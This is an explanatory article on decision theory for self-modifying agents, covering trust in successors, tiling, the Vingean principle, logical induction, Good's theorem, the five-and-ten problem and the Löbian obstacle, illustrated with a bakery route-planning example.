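# Generic and specific claims about one's own future actions in self-modifying agents

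## Why a self-modifying agent must judge actions it cannot predict

A self-modifying agent is a decision-maker, usually a computer program, that can rewrite its own decision procedure or build another program to act in its place. Decision theorists ask when such an agent would keep its procedure and when it would prefer a different one. Most of the literature consists of proofs about idealised agents, and much of it comes from researchers at or associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the safety of advanced AI.

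Suppose a bakery uses a program to choose its delivery van's route. Tonight the program must also decide which procedure will choose tomorrow's route. It can keep its current procedure, which compares the routes and outputs the best one it finds, or install a replacement that always outputs the ring road. The replacement is easy to assess because the program can work out what a day on the ring road is worth. The current procedure is harder to assess because tomorrow's orders will come in overnight, and comparing the routes will take more computing time than the program has this evening. The program must therefore estimate the procedure's value without knowing which route it will choose. Appel's *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* studies an agent in a similar position, which chooses its current action together with the policy that will choose its next one.

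### Expected utility

Agents in this literature compare options by their expected utility. An outcome's utility is a number that measures how good it is for the agent, and an option's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the van can take a bridge or the ring road, and the program gives the bridge a 70 per cent chance of being open. Choosing the bridge has a utility of 10 if it is open and 0 if it is closed, while the ring road has a utility of 6 either way. The bridge then has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, compared with 6 for the ring road.

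The *argmax* is the option with the highest value (here, the bridge), and the *max* is that value (here, 7). An agent can know that it will take the argmax without knowing which option that is or how high the max is.

The conditional expectation E(u | φ) is the expected value of the utility u given that φ is true. To calculate it, one keeps only the possibilities in which φ is true, rescales their probabilities so that they add up to 1, and averages u over them. For example, given that the bridge is closed, crossing it has an expected utility of 0, while taking the ring road still has an expected utility of 6.

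The news may also be about the agent itself. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) contrast a man playing a video game with a robot that is part of the world it acts on. The man is outside the game and can treat it as a function from button presses to results. The robot's own action is a fact about the world, and the robot can have beliefs about it as it can about other facts.

### Successors, trust and tiling

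A *successor* is the agent that acts next, whether it is a later stage of the same agent, a rewritten version or a different algorithm. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) covers all these cases by dividing an agent into "agent-moments", each of which is the agent at the time of a single decision. The bakery's program tonight and the procedure that runs tomorrow are two different agent-moments. One agent-moment *trusts* another when it does not prefer to modify it, given the opportunity. For an agent that maximises expected utility, this means that leaving the successor alone has at least as high an expected utility as any modification it could make.

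Trust in this sense depends on which modifications are available. The bakery's program may trust tomorrow's procedure when the only alternative is the ring-road replacement, but stop trusting it once someone offers a better route planner.

A self-modifying agent that keeps its own algorithm is therefore trusting a successor. An agent that cannot edit itself keeps its algorithm by doing nothing, but tonight's program can edit itself, so it must choose whether to keep its code, and it makes that choice with tonight's beliefs. Even if tomorrow's program has identical code, tonight's program must estimate its results, just as it estimates the results of the replacement.

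A property *tiles* when the agents that have it do not want to remove it from their successors, so it repeats over time as a tile repeats across a floor. The term comes from *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013), which models self-modification with agents that approve the construction of highly similar agents with similar goals. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport doubt that a desirable property will often tile by itself. If the bakery's program can expect punctual deliveries only because its procedure checks every route against the clock, the checking must persist too, or the argument for punctuality holds for only one day.

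They want such results for safety, because a system that starts with good safeguards is of limited use if it would remove them when it got the chance. The same definition of trust also fits a person deciding whether to rely on an AI system. It also provides a test for theories of rational choice, since a theory that advises its followers to switch to another theory is in some sense inconsistent.

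### The Vingean principle

Tonight's program cannot calculate tomorrow's route, so it cannot judge its successor by checking that route in advance. Under the *Vingean principle*, trust in a successor must not depend on predicting its exact actions. The principle is named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who once tried to write a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. The article *Vingean uncertainty* in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, opens with the recollection that the editor John Campbell rejected the story and told Vinge that nobody else could write it either.

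Chess is the standard example. Anyone who could predict the moves of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov, could play at least as well as it did by making the same moves. So its programmers, who were weaker players than Kasparov, had to give up predicting its moves to build a program that could beat him. They still had good reason to expect it to play to win, because they knew how it searched through positions. According to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, as people become more confident in a chess program's strength, they become more certain of the game's result and less certain of the program's next move.

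A reader of that article objected that a person could predict every move by carrying out all of Deep Blue's calculations on paper. That is true, but it would take far longer than any game lasts. The principle is best read as a claim about what a reasoner can predict with the time and computing power it has before it must decide. It also does not hold in very simple games, where the best play is already known and a stronger player cannot improve on it.

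An agent that can't predict a move needs more than sensible probabilities for each possible move. An example from Arbital illustrates why. Suppose that at every turn you write down a probability for each move Deep Blue might make, and a second program, RandomBlue, draws its moves at random using those probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but your forecast of the game is different. When Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, you suspect that the move is stronger than you realized, and you expect to do worse. When RandomBlue makes the same move, you conclude that it drew a bad move by chance, and you expect to win sooner. A competent search's choice of a move is evidence about how good the move is, and the list of probabilities does not contain that evidence.

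The same effect appears in the bakery example. Suppose that tomorrow's procedure will learn whether the bridge is open before it chooses. It will then cross on the 70 per cent of days when crossing is worth 10 and take the ring road on the rest, for an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.8. A device that picked the bridge at random 70 per cent of the time would get only 0.7 × 7 + 0.3 × 6 = 6.7, which is less than the 7 from always heading for the bridge. Tonight's program would give both the same odds of crossing, so it must reason about how the procedure chooses to see that the procedure is worth keeping.

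An agent that simply keeps thinking already has a successor it cannot predict, even if that successor is not a better design. In *Vingean reflection*, Yudkowsky describes a chess player that can reflect on itself and is deciding whether to think for another minute. It cannot know in advance what it will think, because if it did, it would not need the minute. But it would not keep thinking if it expected its further thinking to be aimed at losing.

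The textbook theory of expected utility fits this principle badly. A textbook agent with two days to plan starts from the second day, finds the best action in each situation that could arise, and uses the values of those actions to choose what to do on the first day. It has then already done all the reasoning its successor would do. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announced a paper on the subject by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, counts expected utility maximisation among the frameworks that fail to reflect the principle. Fallenstein and Soares turned to agents that reason about their successors by formal proof. They called this the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available, though they thought it unlikely that real agents would rely on proof alone.

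In that setting the principle becomes a rule of grammar: a successor's actions may appear only inside quantifiers, the logical phrases "for every" and "there is". Tonight's program may not reason from "tomorrow's procedure outputs the bridge, and the bridge gets the bread there on time". It may reason from a sentence of this form:

For every list of orders *o* and every route *a*, if the procedure outputs *a* given *o*, then *a* delivers the bread on time.

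Someone who reads the code might prove this without working out any route if, for instance, the last step of the procedure discards every route that would arrive late. Proof-based agents have their own difficulty with Löb's theorem, which concerns what a formal system can prove about its own proofs. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport apply the idea behind the rule to an agent that works with probabilities. In their main theorem, the agent is certain that its action will be the output of its decision rule but need not know which action that is.

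### Uncertainty about computations

Some of the bakery program's uncertainty tonight is empirical, such as whether the bridge will be open. But even if all the orders were in by midnight and the bridge were certain to be open, the program still could not predict the output of tomorrow's procedure. That output would be mathematically determined, like a digit of π, but the program would not have had time to calculate it.

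Ordinary probability theory does not allow for this second kind of ignorance. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. In standard logic, any statement, such as "1 + 1 = 2", implies every true statement of arithmetic. An agent that obeys probability theory and is sure that 1 + 1 = 2 must therefore be equally sure of every arithmetic truth, including the output of every computation that finishes, so it could never be in the bakery program's position.

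*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives an algorithm for reasoners in that position. It models the reasoner as a market. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and the reasoner's probability for the statement is the price at which it will buy or sell the share. Meanwhile, a slow process of deduction outputs theorems one after another. A reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no efficient trader with a limit on its losses can make unlimited profits over time by trading at the reasoner's prices. A trader is efficient if a computer can generate its strategy in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

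Suppose a logical inductor kept pricing shares in the statement "the *n*th digit of π is a 7" at 15 cents for larger and larger *n*, where each share pays a dollar if the statement is true. A trader who sold one share each time would keep 15 cents in about nine cases out of ten and lose 85 cents in the tenth, an average gain of 5 cents a share. A logical inductor cannot let a trader make that profit forever, so its price must approach 10 cents, long before anyone has computed the digits. The same condition applies to statements about the inductor itself. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor comes to have accurate beliefs about its own current beliefs, and that it learns to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones.

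This last result concerns beliefs, and an agent needs more than that to trust a successor's decisions. The algorithm makes no decisions, as its inventors point out, and its good properties emerge only in the long run, with weak guarantees about how long that takes. Its early probabilities can be almost anything. However, it gives the theory of self-modification a precise model of an agent that can assign a probability tonight to "tomorrow's procedure outputs the bridge" and revise that probability with further thought.

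### Two ways to evaluate an action

In *evidential decision theory*, an agent supposes that it takes an action by conditioning on taking it. The theory recommends the action with the highest E(u | I take the action), the expected value of u given that the agent takes that action. To compare actions this way, the agent must be uncertain which one it will take, because the calculation divides by the probability of each action. Demski and Garrabrant note that if the agent is certain it won't take an action, evaluating that action requires dividing by zero.

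*Causal decision theory* evaluates an action by what would follow if the action were set directly, with everything it does not affect held fixed. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, writes the value of an action A as the sum over K of P(K) × u(A, K), where each K is a complete hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend on what it does, and P(K) is the probability of K.

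The two theories disagree when an action is a sign of something it does not cause. Suppose the road authority forecasts the van's route and, to avoid congestion, often closes the bridge when it expects the van there. The program thinks it is equally likely to take either route. It puts the chance of a closure at 60 per cent if it takes the bridge and zero if it takes the ring road, so the overall chance is 30 per cent. Conditioning gives the bridge a value of 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the program takes the ring road, which is worth 6. Plugging in leaves the chance of a closure at 30 per cent, because the van's route does not cause the forecast. The bridge is then worth 0.7 × 10 = 7, and the program takes it. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) argues that neither theory in its standard form describes an ideal decision procedure. Work on self-modification still uses both,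 and the choice between them affects which theorems can be proved.

Under either theory, tonight's program must evaluate two kinds of claim about its action tomorrow. A *specific claim* names the action, as in "Tomorrow I take the bridge", while a *generic claim* describes the action only by how it is chosen, as in "Tomorrow I take whichever route my procedure outputs". Keeping the procedure has the expected utility of the generic claim. Installing a fixed route has the expected utility of the specific claim about that route, provided that the world responds to the route and not to how the program chose it. If the specific claim about the best route has the higher expected utility, the program will replace its procedure with that route, even though the procedure might have chosen the same route in the morning. When does the generic claim "I will take whichever action I choose" have the same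 expected utility as the specific claim "I will take this best action", and how much does an agent's trust in its successor depend on this equality?

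## What the two kinds of claim say and when their values agree

Suppose an agent has a finite list of possible actions and takes exactly one of them. In its reasoning, it uses the symbol α for the action that its algorithm outputs. A specific claim has the form "α = *a*", where *a* is the name of an action, as in "my algorithm outputs action 4". The simplest generic claim is "I take whichever action my algorithm outputs". For an agent that is certain its action is its algorithm's output, this claim reduces to "α = α".

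The agent has not worked out its output, so for the agent "α = action 4" is neither trivially true nor contradictory, and it can have a probability. To someone who already knew the output, the claim could seem to be one or the other. Demski and colleagues keep the two points of view apart with corner quotes, which mark an expression that must be replaced by its value before the agent considers it. They compare this to a computer template that fills in a user's name. If the agent will take action 4, then "α = ⌜α⌝" is the specific claim "α = action 4", while "α = α" is a tautology.

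The generic claim "α = α" is a tautology, so conditioning on it rules out no possibilities. Its value is therefore E(u), the utility the agent expects before it learns anything about its action. Some other generic claims are informative, such as "I take the action with the highest expected utility." This claim names no action either, but it is a tautology only for an agent whose action is the best one by definition. For an agent that sometimes takes a worse action, its value is higher than E(u).

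### Why the generic claim is an average

Let P(*a*) be the probability the agent gives to taking action *a*. Then

E(u) = Σ P(*a*) × E(u | α = *a*),

where the sum runs over every action with a positive probability. The equation is an instance of a rule that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed in the 1960s. As the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains it, if two statements cannot both be true, the utility of "one or the other" is the average of their utilities, weighted by how probable each is given that one of them is true. The generic claim amounts to "I take action 1, or action 2, or action 3", and so on through the list. On this account the utility of a tautology is also the neutral point between wanting something and not wanting it. The news "I take action 4" is therefore welcome exactly when that specific claim has a higher value than the generic claim.

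An average cannot exceed the largest of the numbers that go into it. Let M be the highest value of E(u | α = *a*) among the actions with positive probability. Because the probabilities add up to 1,

M − E(u) = Σ P(*a*) × (M − E(u | α = *a*)).

No term on the right is negative, so the generic claim's expected utility is at most M. The *equality condition* is the assumption that the generic claim and the specific claim about the best action have the same expected utility. For an agent that evaluates actions by conditioning, it holds exactly when every term is zero, which means that every action with a positive probability has the maximum value M.

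The difference M − E(u) measures how far the agent expects to fall short of the best action. If the agent is 99 per cent sure it will take an action worth 10 and gives the remaining 1 per cent to an action worth 0, the difference is 0.1. The difference shrinks as the bad action becomes less likely, but it reaches zero only when the agent gives that action a probability of zero.

The agent therefore does not need to be certain which action it will take. It may be undecided among twenty actions and still know what its action is worth, provided that all twenty have the same conditional value. This leaves only a little room for the Vingean principle, because the agent may be unsure of its choice only where that uncertainty makes no difference to the utility it expects.

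Models of deliberation use the same average. Pacuit's *Models of Strategic Reasoning* assigns an undecided agent a probability for each act and values its state of indecision at the sum of each act's probability times its utility. In the online simulation *Deliberation Dynamics*, an act is "covetable" to the extent that its expected utility exceeds this sum, and each step of deliberation moves probability towards the covetable acts. Suppose an agent starts with a probability of 0.9 for an act worth 10 and 0.1 for an act worth 0. Its state of indecision is worth 9, so the better act has a covetability of 1. With the simulation's speed constant set to 1, the better act's probability rises to 0.95 after one step and about 0.97 after two. The process settles only when no act is covetable, which means that every act with positive probability ties for best. If the utilities in the model are conditional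 expectations, an agent that deliberates to the end satisfies the equality condition when it stops, even if it didn't at the start.

### Conditioning on an action and plugging it in

The specific claim about an action can have two different values. Conditioning on the action gives E(u | α = *a*), which includes whatever the action is evidence for. Plugging in the action discards that evidence. Soares and Fallenstein describe how to plug in an action using a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. One cuts the arrows that lead into the agent's action, sets the action to *a*, and follows the consequences along the remaining arrows. The plugged-in value is E(u(*a*)), where u(*a*) is the resulting utility.

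For an action *a* with positive probability, the conditional and plugged-in values agree whenever learning that the agent takes *a* would not change its estimate of u(*a*). When they disagree, the averaging argument applies only to the conditional values, because E(u) is an average of those but not necessarily of the plugged-in values. The generic claim can therefore be worth more than every specific claim that the agent evaluates by plugging in the action.

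Three simple cases, made up here as illustrations, separate the possibilities.

In the coin case, a successor will see how a fair coin has landed and press the matching button, left for heads and right for tails. A match earns 1 and a mismatch earns 0. The present agent knows all of this but can't see the coin. The generic claim "my successor presses whichever button it chooses" is worth 1. If the agent learns that the successor presses the left button, it can infer that the coin landed heads, so the conditional value of "left" is also 1, as is that of "right". Plugging in "left" fixes the button without changing the coin, so the two match half the time and the plugged-in value is 1/2.

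In the faulty-agent case, an agent has a 0.9 probability of taking an action worth 10 and a 0.1 probability of a fault that makes it take an action worth 0. The fault does no other damage. The generic claim is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, while the specific claim about the better action is worth 10 under either reading.

In the two-door case, an agent will open one of two doors but does not know which. Each door has a prize worth 10 behind it. The generic claim is worth 10, and so is the specific claim about either door, under either reading.

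| Case | Generic claim | Best specific claim, by conditioning | Best specific claim, by plugging in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin and two buttons | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Faulty agent | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Two equal doors | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The faulty agent has a reason to interfere with its successor, because fixing the better action in place would gain 1. In the coin case, fixing a button in place would lose 1/2. The equality condition fails there when the agent plugs actions in, but this is harmless because the generic claim is worth more than the specific one. For trust, it is enough that the generic claim is worth at least as much as the specific one. Demski and colleagues assume an inequality of this kind, which they call faith in argmax.

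The coin case also shows why an agent should not treat a conditional value as the value of an intervention. Pressing "left" has a conditional value of 1 because the successor presses it only after seeing heads. If the present agent rewrote the successor to press "left" every time, the press would no longer depend on the coin and would be worth 1/2. To match the successor with a specific claim, the agent would have to name a response to each outcome, left for heads and right for tails. That is easy with one coin, but with a night's worth of bakery orders the agent would have to do tomorrow's planning tonight.

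Appel uses a similar example in *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*. An environment rewards an agent for doing the "hamster dance", and the agent is fairly sure but not certain that it remembers the steps. Another policy, the dance policy, would perform them correctly. The claim "the dance policy makes its next move" can have a higher expected utility than "I move my left arm" or a claim about any other movement the agent could name, even though the environment rewards only the movements.

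### Good's theorem on free information

The successor in the coin case is worth more than either fixed button because it looks before it chooses. In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good published a general theorem that free information never lowers the expected value of choosing later. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the theorem to a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. Suppose someone is about to bet on a horse. They know that the champion jockey will ride it, along with many other relevant facts. One probability of a win is correct relative to the fact about the jockey, and another is correct relative to everything they know. Ayer asked why the bettor should prefer the second if both are correct. Good answered that a bettor who uses more evidence can expect to do at least as well.

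Others had reached similar results before Good. Frank Ramsey sketched a proof in the 1920s, in the note *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (published in 1990). Torsell finds a related argument in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, and the statistician L. J. Savage proved a version in 1954.

The proof is short. Suppose the agent can choose an act *j* now, or first make a free observation with several possible results *k*. Let P(*k*) be the probability of each result, and let V(*j*, *k*) be the expected utility of act *j* given result *k*. An agent that chooses now must take the same act whatever the observation would have revealed, so it gets

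max over *j* of Σ P(*k*) × V(*j*, *k*).

An agent that looks first can pick the best act for each result, so it expects

Σ P(*k*) × (max over *j* of V(*j*, *k*)).

The act that is best now is still available after any result, so the best act given that result is worth at least as much. The second sum is therefore at least as large as the first, term by term. The sums are equal only if one act is best, or tied for best, after every result that might occur. In the coin case, either button is worth 1/2 now, and the matching button is worth 1 after either result.

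In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare the agent to a government that wants to maximise total income. Choosing the best tax regime for each state separately must do at least as well as choosing one regime for the whole country, because the government could choose the same regime everywhere. The government can know this without knowing which regime is best for any particular state. Similarly, the agent can see that looking first is at least as good as not looking without working out what it would do afterwards.

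The theorem needs several conditions, and some of them are easy to violate:

- The observation must be free in a strong sense. Ahmed and Salow exclude costs in time and missed opportunities as well as money.
- Observing must not change what the acts are worth. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, recalls a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. Asked at the crucial moment whether he is sure it is dry, he replies that he lit it earlier to check.
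- The possible results must divide the possibilities into separate groups, with no overlaps.
- The agent must be certain that it will update its beliefs by conditioning on the result and then choose the best act.

Ahmed and Salow use an unmarked clock to illustrate what can go wrong when the results overlap. Its single hand can point in any of 60 directions, and a glance can narrow the direction only to the true position and its two neighbours. Before looking, an agent thinks that odd and even positions are equally likely. It can pay 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the position is odd, or the same price for a bet on even, but neither is worth buying. If the hand is at 53, a glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 as possibilities, and two of those are even. The agent now gives "even" a probability of two-thirds, buys the bet on even and loses. The same thing happens at every position, so the glance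 always costs the agent 60 cents. Ahmed and Salow acknowledge that it is disputed whether perception works this way, but the theorem depends on the answer.

The requirement that the agent will choose the best act afterwards matters most for a self-modifying agent. Skyrms imagines a compulsive loser who updates correctly on every observation and then picks the worst act available. More information does not help this person. An agent can use Good's theorem to conclude that a competent successor with more information is worth having, but it must already know that its successor is competent.

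The theorem also depends on how the agent values its acts. Good worked in Savage's theory, which separates acts from the states of the world that determine their consequences. Skyrms shows that the theorem fails if the agent evaluates acts by conditioning on them, as an evidential agent does. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor has put $1,000,000 in an opaque box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone and leave a visible $1,000 behind. Suppose the agent can look inside the opaque box before choosing, and the prediction is reliable for people who get this offer. An evidential agent expects that if it looks, it will take both boxes whatever it sees. Looking is therefore evidence that the box is empty, so the agent declines to look.

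In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz finds that the argument tacitly assumes the equality condition. Schwarz rebuilds the proof to cover both ways of evaluating an act, and at one step has to assume that choosing now has the same expected utility as the best act available now. This assumption is harmless for an agent that evaluates acts by conditioning on them. If the agent is certain to pick an act that is best by its present expectations, every act it might pick ties for best, so the average of their expected utilities equals the maximum.

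The assumption can fail for an agent that plugs actions in, as an example from Schwarz shows. A psychologist has worked out which of two boxes you would pick if you had no evidence about either, and has put $1 in that box. Without further evidence, you can expect to get the dollar. But if you have no idea which box you would pick, plugging in either one gives an expected 50 cents. Now someone offers you a free note that says where the dollar is, which you think is 90 per cent reliable. If you read it, you will follow it and expect 90 cents, so you do better without it. Comparing the 90 cents with the 50 cents would wrongly favour reading the note, because neither specific claim has the value of the choice you would actually make.

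### The action taken and the best action

Suppose an agent that cares only about money can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and is certain it will take the $5. Its overall expected utility is 5, and its expected utility given that it takes the $5 is also 5. The generic claim therefore has the same value as the specific claim about the action it actually takes. This is true of any agent that is certain of its action, however bad the action, because conditioning on something the agent is already certain of doesn't change its expected utility.

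Equality with the *best* action is a stronger requirement. Plugging in the $10 gives 10, so this agent fails it. Conditioning gives no value for the $10, because the agent gives that action a probability of zero. If M is the highest value among the actions with positive probability, as in the derivation above, then $5 is the only candidate and the agent meets the requirement trivially. An agent can therefore meet the requirement under conditioning and still get $5 less than it could have.

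The *five-and-ten problem* is that some natural designs for agents meant to maximise money lead to this position. The wiki entry *5 and 10* gives an informal version in which an agent supposes that it will take the $5. It knows that it always takes the larger amount, so it infers that $5 must be more than $10, and it takes the $5.

A precise version uses an agent that searches for proofs. It looks for a proof that taking the $5 leads to one amount of money and taking the $10 leads to a smaller amount. If it finds one, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Consider this sentence:

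If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0.

Suppose the sentence has a proof and the agent searches long enough to find it. The agent then takes the $5. The first half of the sentence is true because the agent gets $5. The second half is true because the agent does not take the $10, and in standard logic an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false. So if the sentence is provable, it is true, and the agent's formal system can prove this. By Löb's theorem, if a system can prove that a sentence is true if provable, it can prove the sentence itself. An agent with enough time therefore finds the proof and takes the $5.

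Making the agent slightly uncertain about its action ensures that the conditional value is defined, but does not make it sensible. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that is almost certain to take the worse of two actions and would take the better one only if cosmic rays hit its circuits. Given that it takes the better action, the agent concludes that it has been damaged and would pay to be reset. In a similar case, suppose the agent assigns a probability of 0.001 to taking the $10 and expects that doing so would mean $8 worth of damage. The conditional value of the $10 is then 2, instead of the 10 it would be worth without the damage, while that of the $5 is 5. The agent's overall expected utility is 0.999 × 5 + 0.001 × 2 = 4.997, so it almost satisfies the equality condition.

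Appel's version of the equality condition concerns the action the agent actually takes. If the agent is going to take action 4, then "I take an action" should have the same expected utility as action 4. In Appel's setting, the action taken is also the best one according to the agent's own conditional expectations, because the agent by definition takes the action with the highest conditional value. Those expectations can be badly wrong, as the five-and-ten problem shows.

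### Whose expectations, and at what time

When a successor chooses, it may know things that the present agent does not. In the bakery example, tomorrow's procedure will pick a route after learning whether the bridge is open, so the value of the generic claim tonight is 8.8.

Tonight's program gets two other values for the bridge. If the procedure chooses the bridge, the bridge must be open, so the conditional value is 10. If the program plugs in the bridge, the chance that it is open stays at 70 per cent, and the value is 7. The equality condition fails under both readings, although the procedure could hardly do better. A program that mistook the 10 for the value of installing a fixed bridge route would replace a procedure worth 8.8 with a route worth 7, because fixing the route doesn't affect whether the bridge is open.

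The discrepancies are gone by the time the procedure chooses. If the bridge is open, the procedure assigns an expected value of 10 to both its own choice and the bridge, and if the bridge is closed, it assigns 6 to both its own choice and the ring road. The equality condition holds for the successor on both kinds of day, under either reading.

*Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* therefore states the condition for the expectations that an agent has at step *n*, when it chooses its *n*th action. The agent at step *n* − 1 decides whether to keep this successor. It does not yet know what its successor's expectations will be, so it can only form an expectation about them. For instance, tonight's program assigns probability 0.7 to tomorrow's procedure expecting a utility of 10 and probability 0.3 to it expecting 6, which gives an average of 8.8.

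For that average to count in favour of the successor, the present agent must also believe that its successor's expectations will be accurate on average. Appel adds this as a separate assumption: given a statement φ, the utility the agent expects at step *n* − 1 must equal the utility it expects its later self to expect. In symbols,

E*ₙ₋₁*(E*ₙ*(u) | φ) = E*ₙ₋₁*(u | φ).

Appel notes that this is false in general. Suppose φ is "the bridge is open", and tomorrow's procedure will have to send the van over the bridge without knowing whether φ is true. Given φ, tonight's program expects a utility of 10, but it also expects tomorrow's procedure to expect only 7. The assumption becomes plausible when the later agent is sure to know whether φ is true before it forms its expectations.

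## Why proof-based agents struggle with generic claims

The agent in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's *Tiling Agents* acts only on proof. It has a goal G, such as "the bread arrives on time", and a formal system T, which is a set of axioms with rules for deriving theorems from them. It takes an action *b* only if T proves that taking *b* achieves the goal:

T ⊢ *b* → G.

The symbol ⊢ means "proves", and the arrow means "if … then". This agent considers only whether an action has a proof, and does not weigh probabilities or degrees of success.

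Building a successor is also an action, so the parent needs a proof that building it achieves G. Suppose the bakery's program and tomorrow's procedure both work this way. The procedure will take a route only after proving in its own system, T′, that the route gets the bread there on time.

If tonight's program can work out that the procedure will take the bridge, it only has to prove for itself that the bridge achieves G. It doesn't matter how the procedure chose the bridge, or whether T′ is reliable.

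If the program can't name the route, it knows only what it can learn from the procedure's code, which is that T′ proves *b* → G for whatever route *b* the procedure takes. To conclude that the bread will arrive, the program must also prove that T′ is *sound*, at least for statements of this kind, meaning that any such statement T′ proves is true. Checking some of the routes is not enough to prove this for all such statements.

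*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) gives a simpler case. A machine builds an assistant to prove theorems for it in the same formal system it uses. The machine is permitted to act once it has verified a statement A, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. But the report shows only that A is provable, and the machine can't infer A from "A is provable". It has to check the proof line by line, even though the report already shows that the check will succeed.

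Weaver shows that letting the machine act whenever it proves that A is provable is too narrow a repair. If the condition for acting is that A(*n*) holds for every number *n*, the machine may prove that each of A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on has a proof, yet be unable to prove that condition. No consistent system of the relevant kind can always make this inference, because it could then prove its own consistency.

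### Löb's theorem

Write □φ for "T proves φ". Löb's theorem, which also lies behind the five-and-ten problem, states:

If T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

By Löb's theorem, a system can prove "if φ is provable in this system, then φ is true" only when it can already prove φ. The theorem applies to every system that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms a computer could list.

Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which states that no consistent system of this kind proves its own consistency. Suppose T proves □φ → φ, and add the axiom "φ is false" to T to form a new system. The new system proves that T does not prove φ, since otherwise φ would be true. But if T does not prove φ, then adding "φ is false" to T cannot produce a contradiction. The new system can prove this too, so it proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's theorem it must be inconsistent. Since adding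 "φ is false" to T produces a contradiction, T proves φ.

Now suppose that the bakery's program and tomorrow's procedure both use T.

1. From the procedure's code, the program proves that for every route *b*, if the procedure takes *b*, then □(*b* → G).
2. To conclude that G will hold, it needs to prove that for every route *b*, □(*b* → G) → (*b* → G).
3. Let *r* be the route that ends in the river. If T proves line 2, it proves □(*r* → G) → (*r* → G).
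4. By Löb's theorem, T then proves *r* → G.
5. The same argument works for every other route, so the program's test approves all of them.

A program whose test rules anything out therefore cannot prove line 2, which it needs in order to approve the procedure. This is the *Löbian obstacle*, and it applies even when the procedure is an exact copy of the program. The specific claim "the procedure takes the bridge" can pass the test while the generic claim "the procedure takes whichever route it has proved good" fails it, even if the procedure will in fact take the bridge.

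Limits on computing time do not remove the difficulty. Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited memory and speed.

The obstacle also arises for agents whose goals are not all-or-nothing. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) studies an agent that compares expected utilities. It has a safe fallback action (the ring road, say) and a clever component that it does not fully trust. The agent takes an action the component suggests only if the component also supplies a valid proof that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. A successor of the same design should do at least as well as its own fallback, because it either takes the fallback or has a proof that its chosen action is no worse.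 Anyone who believes that T is sound will accept this argument, but the agent can't carry it out inside T. If it could, it could use Löb's theorem to prove that every possible action is at least as good as the fallback, which would make the fallback the worst policy.

Soares (2014), in *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, rebuilds the proof for agents that plug in their actions. The new proof lets the parent be unsure whether its edit will work, since a cosmic ray or another agent might spoil it. The proof holds if the attempt, after allowing for that risk, has at least the expected utility of the parent's fallback. But the parent must still be able to prove that the successor's system is sound.

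The same difficulty affects the Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) describes it as a self-referential system that can rewrite any part of its own code once an internal search finds the required proof. Fallenstein and Soares point out that the machine can't approve another Gödel machine that uses the same axioms. It also has trouble proving that any change is an improvement, because it can't prove that its axioms are consistent. If they were inconsistent, its checker would accept a proof of anything and might happen to approve the best possible policy. The machine therefore can't prove that a rewrite would be strictly better than staying as it is.

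### A chain of ever weaker systems

Löb's theorem allows a system to prove that a weaker one is sound. Fallenstein and Soares describe a chain that begins with T₀ = ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Each system Tₙ₊₁ is Tₙ plus axioms stating that whatever Tₙ proves is true. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅. After seven rewrites the agent is using T₀, where the chain ends. Starting from T₁₀₀₀ only postpones the end, and every rewrite leaves the agent able to prove less.

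*Naturalistic trust among AIs* uses a parable to explain why the systems have to get weaker. A mathematician is sure of a theorem because her advisor proved it. The advisor's proof relied on her own advisor having proved it, and so on without end. Infinitely many people have "proved" the theorem, but nobody has given an argument for it. Löb's theorem rules this out by requiring each advisor to use a weaker system than her student, so somebody must eventually prove the theorem without relying on an advisor's proof.

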